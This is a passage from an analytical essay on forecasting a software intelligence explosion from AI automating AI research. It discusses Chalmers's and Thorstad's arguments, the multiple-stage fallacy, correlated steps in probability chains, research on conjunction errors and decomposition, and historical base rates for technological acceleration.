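"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should eventually be able to produce it deliberately. The second premise depends on how people build AI. Improving a learning algorithm should produce a more intelligent system, but copying a human brain more faithfully would stop increasing intelligence beyond a certain point. The third rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, each system can improve on the last by as much as the last improved on the one before it, and enough generations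 lead to AI++.

Every premise of Chalmers's argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost trivially true. His conclusion is therefore conditional on the absence of defeaters. If someone gives AI++ a 90 percent probability without defeaters, and gives the absence of defeaters 50 percent, the probability of AI++ without defeaters occurring is 45 percent. The total probability of AI++ also includes any chance that it arrives despite defeaters.

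Chalmers considered a lack of motivation, or active prevention, the most likely defeater. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first. The five-step chain covers this defeater under deployment and most of the proportionality thesis under returns. Chalmers also worried that self-amplifying abilities, such as programming, might improve without improving the abilities people care about. The five-step chain has no separate step for this, because it uses the Epoch index as the measure of progress instead.

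Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the assumptions about growth. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He thought Turing's design ability was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, cannot show that the pattern will continue. He also says the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was not obviously small. Both objections succeed against the example, which leaves the proportionality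 thesis with little direct support.

Thorstad's more general objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. He notes that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that only a huge increase in labour and capital kept chips improving at the usual rate. But when AI systems do the research, their progress can increase the number of AI researchers, and *r* measures whether that number grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. The chip figures look favourable by this measure. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of capacity. That effort included capital as well as labour, and the same ratio need not apply to AI software, but the example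 shows that falling research productivity is compatible with very high returns.

Economists have the same argument about growth in general. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give a rapidly expandable AI workforce as one reason growth might accelerate about tenfold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* objects that accelerating growth despite diminishing returns requires "mammoth assumptions", including that the benefits of new knowledge fully offset those diminishing returns.

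Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. This is a good reason not to equate computing power with intelligence, but whether the gains are linear depends on the units. Chalmers concedes that his own argument could work on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the effect of better algorithms on capability by the effect of capability on research. Changing the scale of capability makes one effect larger and the other smaller by the same factor, so the product stays the same.

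The objections about bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger, particularly against claims of long-lasting growth. As a warning, Thorstad describes a curve that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection of about 11 billion people by 2100. Chalmers's AI++ would require growth to continue through a great many improvements. Three years' worth of progress in twelve months requires far less, and Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His objections should therefore lower the probability of the duration step a lot for AI++ and less for the threefold claim.

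He also argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. The burden of proof determines who has to produce the arguments, but a forecaster still has to choose a probability. If the claim seems extraordinary because ideas run out and bottlenecks limit progress, a forecaster who lowers the estimate for those reasons, and then again because the claim is extraordinary, counts the same evidence twice.

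### How many steps to use

A chain should separate questions that rest on different evidence. Chalmers's third premise combines returns, bottlenecks and duration, so two people who disagree about it may not discover that one is worried about chips and the other about the supply of ideas. An analyst can also split too finely, for example by dividing deployment into approval by the board, investors, regulators and the public. Those approvals tend to occur together, so once the first few are in place, the rest are very likely. A forecaster who still gives each one a moderate probability will get an overall probability that is far too low, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy.

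Molly values a possible step by how much the forecaster would learn about the final question from its outcome. A step is of little use if it is almost certain to happen or if its outcome would barely change the final estimate. The most useful steps differ between people. Someone who thinks of research mainly as running experiments may treat returns and bottlenecks as a single question, while someone who thinks of it as a search for ideas may need a separate question for each.

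Two sound decompositions of the same claim should still give the same probability, because they divide up the same futures. In the earlier table of 100 futures, starting with capability gave 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 percent. Starting with acceleration gives 0.32 × 0.94, which is also 30 percent. The 0.94 is there because AI could do the research in 30 of the 32 futures with acceleration.

People's actual estimates often fail this test. In an example of Molly's, an expert first gives a claim about 10 percent. The expert then considers a related event, estimates the claim with and without it, and arrives at 13 percent. For example, the event might have a probability of 20 percent, and the claim 45 percent if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't:

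0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.13

The expert can't consistently hold both 10 and 13 percent. Molly doesn't make the expert reconcile them right away, because the difference shows that thinking about the event changed the expert's mind, so the event probably matters. When two people have different trees, she suggests that each put their own probabilities on the other's tree. They can then see whether they disagree about how likely a step is, how much it matters, or how closely it is tied to the others.

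## When multiplying steps misleads

If ten steps each have a 90 percent chance, given that the earlier ones happen, the chance that all ten happen is 35 percent. At 95 percent each it is 60 percent, and at 80 percent it is 11 percent. Few people can tell whether they are 90 or 95 percent sure of something, yet over ten steps that difference multiplies the answer by 1.7. The gap is smaller with five steps, where 90 percent each gives 59 percent and 95 percent each gives 77 percent, which is a good reason to keep a chain short.

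Errors in the step estimates partly cancel out if some estimates are too high and others too low. They distort the product most when the estimates are all too high or all too low.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy" that combines three errors, which he thinks usually make the estimated probability too low. Jeff Kaufman quotes and replies to his argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

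People multiply the unconditional probabilities of the stages instead of the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones happened. Even people who know the difference tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising event changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

Multiplying steps can also mislead when there is more than one way to reach a stage, because the claim can then come true even if some of the listed stages never happen.

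People prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. Someone who hesitates to go above 80 percent on anything will give almost any claim a tiny probability if it is split into enough stages. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to add stages.

Yudkowsky's main example was Nate Silver, the election forecaster behind FiveThirtyEight. In the summer of 2015, Silver described "six stages of doom" that Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination would face. If Trump had even odds of surviving each stage, his chance of surviving all six would be less than 2 percent. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver later put Trump's chances at "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent". Six months after that, he wrote that Trump would win the nomination and that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

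Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by his opinion of Trump in 2015, rather than the opinion he would hold after watching Trump survive the earlier ones. According to the blog post *Did data journalism lose*, Trump's success might have been short-lived in July 2015, but by January 2016 he had lasted long enough for the nomination rules to favour him. Someone forecasting in July could reasonably have doubted that Trump would still be leading in January, but should have given the remaining stages high probabilities on the assumption that he was.

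One upset doesn't prove that the method is at fault, since candidates with a 10 percent chance should win one time in ten.

### The defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of his own chances with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a society able to do it would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered routes other than simulation, but gave the main one, physical revival, less than a 0.1 percent chance because the chemicals used in freezing are toxic. He wanted cryonics to work, so he was not looking for a low answer, and he had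 chosen the probability at which he would sign up before building the model.

He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. His first version also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version.

Kaufman also defended the method in general. Companies often predict how many potential customers will buy something by estimating the share that gets through each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share. But a company can count the customers who reach each stage, so each share it calculates is already conditional on the stages before it. Forecasters have no past cases of AI systems taking over AI research, so they have to guess how likely a chip shortage would be afterward. The method's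 success in business is therefore better evidence for the arithmetic than for the guesses in a forecast about RSI.

The chain rule is a theorem and holds however closely the events are related, so a low product isn't wrong just because it has many factors. Some claims are improbable because they need many things to go right. A critic of a low estimate has to identify a factor that is too low or a route to the outcome that the estimate leaves out.

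Advocates can make the opposite error by listing many routes to an outcome and adding up their probabilities. Suppose there are five routes to faster AI progress, each with a 20 percent chance of working. Adding the probabilities gives 100 percent, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If they all depend on the same thing, such as a large supply of undiscovered ideas, the chance could be as low as 20 percent. People usually make this error without writing out the sum, by saying that AI progress could accelerate in many ways and leaving the impression that one of them is bound to work.

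### When the steps share a cause

Suppose a forecaster believes AI research is either easy or hard to automate and speed up, with a 50 percent chance of each. If it is easy, each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 30 percent chance. Within each case, the steps are independent.

Since the forecaster doesn't know which world is real, each step taken alone has a probability of 60 percent. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 8 percent. But all five steps happen 59 percent of the time in the easy world and 0.2 percent of the time in the hard world, so the true probability is the average of the two, 30 percent.

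The 8 percent is too low because every success is evidence that the world is easy. The chain rule still works if the probabilities rise accordingly:

| Step | Chance that the world is easy, given the earlier steps | Chance of the step, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
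| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |

A forecaster who understands this but adjusts only halfway, using about 68 percent for the second step instead of 75 and so on, gets 16 percent. Adjusting too little, the error Yudkowsky describes, lowers the estimate here by almost half.

In a forecast about RSI, the common cause might be that most AI research is methodical engineering, as Jack Clark believes. If he is right, AI systems will master the work sooner, developers will have more reason to hand it over, and the systems will depend less on rare insights. If a sceptic doubts all three and the first two then happen, the people who predicted them probably understood AI research better than the sceptic did, including the parts still in dispute.

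It is often easier to estimate the whole chain separately for each world and then average the results, as in the example. The forecaster then doesn't have to work out how much each success should change the probability of the next step.

Success at one step can also make a later step less likely. For example, AI systems that can do all AI research may frighten governments into restricting them. If two steps each have a 60 percent chance when considered separately, but success at the first cuts the chance of the second to 40 percent, the chance of both is 24 percent. Multiplying the two separate chances gives 36 percent, which is too high.

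### A ten-step estimate for AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a chain of ten steps to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). It was written for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that can learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems deployed at scale for under $25 an hour. Each step's probability is meant to be conditional on the earlier steps.

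| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI does not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
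| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered the multiple-stage fallacy and wrote that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". The steps would need an average probability of about 79 percent for their product to reach even 10 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied ignoring parallel routes, saying that their steps did not assume any particular kind of algorithm. They also denied using unconditional probabilities. For example, they expected much faster construction of chip factories in a world on its way to AGI, but also a higher risk of war and regulation.

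Critics still objected that the estimate required more conditions to hold than necessary. It assumes every step must succeed, although many of the underlying quantities can make up for one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and more capable AI can manage with worse robots. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, and only their total matters, the total has an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

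This criticism applies to some steps more than others. For the cost step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined a range of possible computing needs with a range of possible hardware improvements, so good software can make up for poor hardware in that estimate. But they treated chip production as a separate step, and they wrote that expanding it would be easy if AGI needed few chips and nearly impossible if it needed very many. They expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold. If AGI nonetheless costs less than $25 an hour, it probably needs relatively little computing power, so their 46 percent estimate for chip production looks low in that case.

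Critics also complained that wars and depressions only delay AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures already allow for this. They put the chance of a severe depression at about 10 percent over 20 years and assumed that half of such depressions would push AGI past 2043, which gives the 5 percent risk in the table. But the size of that risk depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. A three-year delay would push AGI past 2043 if it would have arrived in 2041, but not if it would have arrived in 2032.

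By 2026, some of their inputs look too low. AI systems' progress on research tasks, and the amount of research that Anthropic now hands to them, are evidence for the algorithms step, although neither shows that AI can learn nearly every human job. The 16 percent for the cost step also seems low now, at least for mental work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could match 20 million researchers, assuming that human-level systems cost no more to run than present ones. At $25 an hour and 2,000 hours a year each, those researchers would cost $1 trillion a year, far more than OpenAI spends on computing.

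The evidence on other steps is mixed or missing. Progress in writing code is weak evidence about progress in robotics. Local opposition to data centres makes it harder to expand chips and power, and political concern about AI has grown. The risk of a derailing war before the deadline shrinks a little as the deadline approaches. If the annual risk is constant, the chance of avoiding such a war rises from 70 percent as of mid-2023 to about 74 percent as of October 2026.

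If an analyst raised the algorithms step to 90 percent, the learning step to 70 percent and the cost step to 60 percent, and left the other steps unchanged, the final estimate would rise tenfold, to about 4 percent. Even with all three at 100 percent, it would be only 10 percent, because the steps for robots, factories and possible derailments would still lower it.

For a forecast about RSI, the choice of claim matters more than any of these adjustments. A software intelligence explosion doesn't require cheap robots, mass production of chips or AI that can do nearly every job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that AGI as intelligent as humans might be writing well-cited scientific papers before 2043 and still be too expensive to count. Their 0.4 percent is therefore compatible with a much higher probability for the five-step claim. If the five-step claim came true, several of their steps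 would become more likely, since the AI systems could help develop the missing algorithms and the robots.

### How people judge compound claims

Yudkowsky's objection is that multiplying steps produces estimates that are too low, but psychologists have mostly found that people give estimates that are too high when asked to judge a compound event as a whole.

In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known experiment, participants read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and then ranked several statements about her by probability. More than 85 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", which breaks the conjunction rule. Costello and Watts (2016) point out in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that the error is far less common with other material, at rates as low as 10 percent. It is most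 frequent when one part is improbable, the other is probable, and the probable part makes the improbable one more likely. It doesn't require a stereotype like Linda's, since people in another experiment made the error just as often about the eyes and hair colour of imaginary aliens.

Forecasts about RSI can easily have this structure. "AI progress triples by 2030" may sound improbable, while "AI does most AI research by 2030" sounds more likely and makes the tripling easier to believe. A forecaster who estimates the tripling alone on one day and both claims together on another may give the two together a higher probability.

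People also misjudge longer chains. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the whole series by the probability of its parts. They overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, seven independent events with a 90 percent chance each all happen only 48 percent of the time, but someone who judges by the 90 percent figure will expect more.

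Practice doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating the probability that several events will all happen. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience with the component events. Participants' estimates then tracked the true probabilities more closely, but they overestimated the combinations as much as before. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) found that people use different strategies in different situations, so there may be no single correction.

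For claims joined by "or", people err in the other direction. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone or B alone, as if averaging the two. Someone who does this with the routes to faster AI progress will underestimate the chance that at least one of them works.

These findings don't contradict Yudkowsky. The experiments are about people who judge the whole claim directly, and his fallacy is about people who judge the steps and multiply. Costello and Watts propose a model in which the same habit could cause both errors. They assume that people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened, but misread each case with a small probability *d*. The average estimate of a true probability *P* is then:

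(1 − 2*d*) × *P* + *d*

Misreading pulls every estimate towards 50 percent. Suppose *d* is 10 percent, and each of ten steps has a true probability of 95 percent given the earlier ones. The whole claim then has a true probability of 60 percent, and a direct judgement would average 58 percent. But the estimate for each step would average 86 percent, and multiplying ten of these gives 22 percent. If the whole claim had a true probability of only 5 percent, a direct judgement would average 14 percent. So if forecasters make errors like these, their direct estimates will tend to be too high for improbable claims, and multiplying their estimates for many likely steps will tend to give too low a result. The model describes memory of past events, so it may not apply to unprecedented ones.

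The tendency to avoid extreme probabilities can raise a product as well as lower it. If a step has a true probability of 10 percent and a forecaster won't go below 30 percent, that error alone makes the product three times too high.

Listing possible causes can also distort estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, which included a branch for all other problems. When some of the major branches were removed, people should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" to cover the missing reasons. They raised it far too little, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. An analyst who draws a tree for RSI is likely to underrate any obstacle or route the tree leaves out. Splitting one obstacle into several, on the other hand, can make failure seem more likely although nothing has changed.

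### Whether splitting a question improves the forecast

Most of the direct evidence comes from estimates of quantities. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten quantities to estimate, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. They randomly assigned people to estimate the answer directly or to estimate several parts, which the researchers then multiplied.

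Splitting a problem into parts improved estimates for five of six problems with very large and unfamiliar answers. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, and split estimates by a factor of 1.9. But splitting made estimates worse for three of four problems with small answers. The average error for the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. People disagreed about each part of this problem as much as they disagreed about the whole, so splitting it had not made it any easier.

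MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting an estimate into parts works when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If two estimates are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. They advise using a direct estimate when the answer is neither extreme nor very uncertain.

It isn't clear how this applies to probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities, such as a 1 in 100 million chance of dying from botulism next year, as another kind of extreme value. Most serious estimates for RSI are much larger. But they are very uncertain, and the errors in the steps often share a cause, which is when splitting does worst.

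Hardly anyone has tested whether multiplying conditional probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. In 2006 Lawrence and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on judgement in forecasting and found surprisingly few comparisons of any kind between direct forecasts and forecasts split into parts. The successful ones mostly dealt with data over time, where people estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. The review also cited a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people out. In a basic experiment on yes-or-no events, four forecasters spending 20 minutes on each forecast could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, half of them split and half direct. Until somebody does this at a decent scale, there is little evidence for either Yudkowsky's claim that the method gives probabilities that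 are too low or Kaufman's confidence in it.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They had a language model forecast 500 questions about events in late 2025, then repeated the forecasts after another model had researched three to five smaller questions for each one. The smaller questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. When they redrew the set of questions at random many times, the forecasts with smaller questions scored better in 94.4 percent of the draws.

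This result is encouraging, but it doesn't test the chain rule, because the forecasting model used the answers to the smaller questions as background and gave a probability without multiplying anything. It also had more research to work with, some of it two days newer. The improvement came from better calibration, and the forecasts became slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. So the smaller questions may have helped more by correcting overconfidence or a general lean towards one answer than by showing which events would happen.

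Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, split claims into a tree and combined the parts with a weighted sum, because random errors tend to average out in a sum. They tested the system on 736 forecasts, mostly about economics and finance, and report that it improved accuracy by an average of 15.84 percent over other methods. A weighted sum suits claims that many factors make more or less likely, such as whether a share price will rise, but not claims that require every part to be true. With five parts at 90 percent and equal weights, the sum is 90 percent, while multiplying them as independent necessary steps gives 59 percent. If one necessary step were impossible, the whole claim would be too, but the sum would still be 72 percent. This resembles the averaging that Carlson and Yates found in people.

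A third system, described in *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), leaves the claim whole. A language model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a fixed formula combines these judgements with a starting probability. This makes it easier to see which evidence moved the forecast, but the system can still count the same information twice if, for example, two news articles rely on one press release.

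People who ask a chatbot to split a forecast should check the wording of their request. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model for "independent (or semi-independent)" components. That is a sensible way to list topics to research, but the components of a claim about RSI are rarely independent, and anyone who multiplies their separate probabilities will repeat the mistake of the five 60s.

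### How to spot the errors

An analyst can usually find these errors by looking for a future that the numbers handle badly.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | How it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring that one success makes the next more likely | Too low | The later probabilities would be the same if the earlier steps had failed. |
| Ignoring that one success makes the next less likely | Too high | The chance of new restrictions is the same for weak AI as for powerful AI. |
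| Leaving out a route | Too low | The analyst can describe a future in which a step fails and the claim is still true. |
| Leaving out a necessary step | Too high | The analyst can describe a future in which every step succeeds and the claim is still false. |
| Turning a trade-off into separate gates | Too low | A surplus in one step would make up for a shortfall in another. |
| Middling numbers for likely steps | Too low | Merging two steps and estimating them together raises the answer. |
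| Middling numbers for unlikely steps | Too high | No step is below 20 or 30 percent, even where the evidence is strongly against it. |
| Adding routes that overlap | Too high | The total passes 100 percent, or one discovery would block several routes at once. |
| Judging the whole by how good the story sounds | Too high | The whole claim gets a higher probability than one of its parts. |

It also helps to imagine 100 futures and count how many fail at each step. With five steps at 60 percent, 40 futures fail at the first step, 24 at the second, 14 at the third, 9 at the fourth and 5 at the last, which leaves 8. An analyst can then ask whether AI research would really stall at the fourth step in 9 of the 22 futures where the first three succeeded. In the example with easy and hard worlds, only about 5 futures fail at the fourth step, because most of the hard worlds have already dropped out.

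## Base rates from the history of technology

Each step in the chain needs a starting probability. One way to get it is to find a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and calculate the base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome happened.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used four reference classes to estimate how likely a single year of research was to produce AGI, judged before anyone had tried. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money.

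| Reference class | Chance of success in one year |
| --- | --- |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Less than 1 in 130 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100 |
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50 |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson thought they were the least like AGI and the ambitious technologies were the most relevant. He listed 11 ambitious technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 had succeeded, so he had to guess how much to allow for the fields that failed. With a guess of 1 in 3,000, his method gave a 0.5 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and with 1 in 50 it gave 12 percent.

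The reference-class problem is that every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data can't determine which class to use. A class is informative to the extent that the factors that drove its outcomes also affect the new case, so people who disagree about what drives AI progress will choose different classes. No class contains a case of AI systems taking over AI research, so none gives a base rate for the whole claim, but four kinds of history are relevant to parts of it.

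### Research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much progress a given amount of research produces. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers.

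"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the source of the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity for computer chips that Thorstad cites. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing about 35 percent a year, while research effort grew about 6.8 percent a year. The fall is 8-fold when counting only the share of each firm's research that its patents tie to semiconductors, and about 350-fold for Intel alone.

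Research productivity also fell 41-fold in the American economy as a whole between the 1930s and the 2000s, and 52-fold in corn seed between 1969 and 2009. In drug development it had fallen 11-fold by 2007, though it later partly recovered. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms in the sample. Cotton was an exception, but only when the count of research included work on pesticides and herbicides.

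These results inform the returns step. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, this matches the earlier figure of about 5, and even the Intel figures give about 2.6. For crops, the return is only 0.2 to 0.3, because yields grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year while seed research grew by 4.5 to 7.9 percent, depending on the crop.

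The class includes cases far above and far below 1, the threshold for acceleration under full automation. The starting probability for the returns step therefore depends on the analogy chosen, and is high if AI software is like computer chips and low if it is like corn. The choice of units also matters, since a chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful. Direct estimates for AI software, where they exist, should therefore count for more than either analogy.

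### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for technologies that jumped ahead of their earlier trends, and measured each jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to get as far. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. One was the first nuclear weapon, in 1945. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the new weapon had about 4,500 times its power.

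Of the 38 trends in the study, 32 percent had at least one jump of this size. But the trends were long, so the rate of such jumps was only about 0.1 percent a year, or 1 percent a decade. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) began with around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" jump. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would be 8 percent.

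The five-step claim requires three years' worth of progress in twelve months, which would put AI only two years ahead of its trend. Grace ignored jumps of less than ten years. Neither of the AI trends in the study had a jump that large, but a 2008 chess result was four years ahead, and AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. So AI has made jumps of the necessary size, although these were single results on narrow tests and the claim concerns an index of many tests.

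Grace also found that jumps often come with a lasting change of pace, which matters for the duration step. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the brightness of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. One counterexample is the Egyptian pyramids, which raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146 in about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years afterward.

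The history of transatlantic travel suggests how gradual progress in AI could produce a jump. Aeroplanes got steadily faster from 1903, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly far enough. It crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. AI research would have a similar threshold if people set its pace until AI systems can do nearly all of the work. Years of steady improvement in those systems could then speed up research all at once. A forecaster would have to watch both the pace of research and the share of the work that AI systems can do.

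### Growth of the world economy

The largest accelerations on record are in economic growth. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes the history of the world economy as a few long periods of steady growth. In round numbers, the economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming, then about 65 times faster again with industry. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

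The base rate of such changes depends on whether one counts by years or by growth. Two changes in roughly 12,000 years is a rate of about 0.2 percent a decade. But Hanson noticed that the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, which is about eight doublings. Eight doublings at the industrial rate take 120 years, so one change every eight doublings is about 8 percent a decade, roughly 50 times the first rate. Counting by growth seems more sensible, because little happened in most of the 12,000 years. Davidson similarly weighted each year by its technological progress, which produced the limit of 1 in 130 a year.

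Other economists see a continuous acceleration rather than Hanson's separate periods. Ord describes a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. This hyperbolic growth, like the mathematical explosion, reaches infinity at a definite date. David Roodman added random variation to such a model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and his central projection reached infinity in about 2047. He took this as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run rather than as a literal forecast.

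The curve has fitted badly since the 1960s. As people became richer they had fewer children, so growth in output no longer produced more researchers at the old rate. AI systems could restore that link if output can fund more of them. But hyperbolic growth can end abruptly. Grace found a hyperbolic trend in the size of British warships that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

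The history of economic growth is mainly relevant to the duration step and to the broader claim that AI brings rapid progress, by whatever means. It makes a large, lasting acceleration seem less outlandish than it would from the last century alone. But the evidence comes from only two transitions and from estimates of ancient output that are largely guesswork, and both transitions took far longer than the few years in the claim.

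### Technologies that helped to make their successors

Cunningham and colleagues observe that, in a loose sense, almost any technology in human history has contributed to its own improvement. Machine tools, for example, cut the parts for better machine tools. In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson bored accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines, and one of those engines then blew air into Wilkinson's furnaces.

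Nobody seems to have systematically counted the cases in which a technology was used to improve itself, but the use of computers to design computer chips is the best documented. If feedback from better tools were enough to speed up progress, chip density should have grown faster as design software improved. Bloom and colleagues found that it grew at a steady rate, which took ever more research to sustain. Researchers used improving computers throughout that period, so the fall in research productivity already includes the effect of better computers.

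That is evidence against the partial-automation route in the tree. It is much weaker evidence about full automation, because engineers still had to decide what to build. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if computing speed doubled every two years and the researchers ran on the computers. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year and the next six months, and the infinite series would take four years in total. The example assumes that the work never gets harder and that factories can keep up. But with returns as high as those for chips, the work could get much harder without stopping the acceleration.

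### Laplace's rule

Capability, the first step in the chain, has never been achieved, so its base rate is zero however many attempts one counts. Zero can't be the right probability, because the same reasoning would rule out anything new. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases.

Suppose that each year has the same chance *p* of success, and that before the first year every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. For a given *p*, the probability of *N* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Averaging over all values of *p* gives:

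∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᴺ d*p* = 1 / (*N* + 1)

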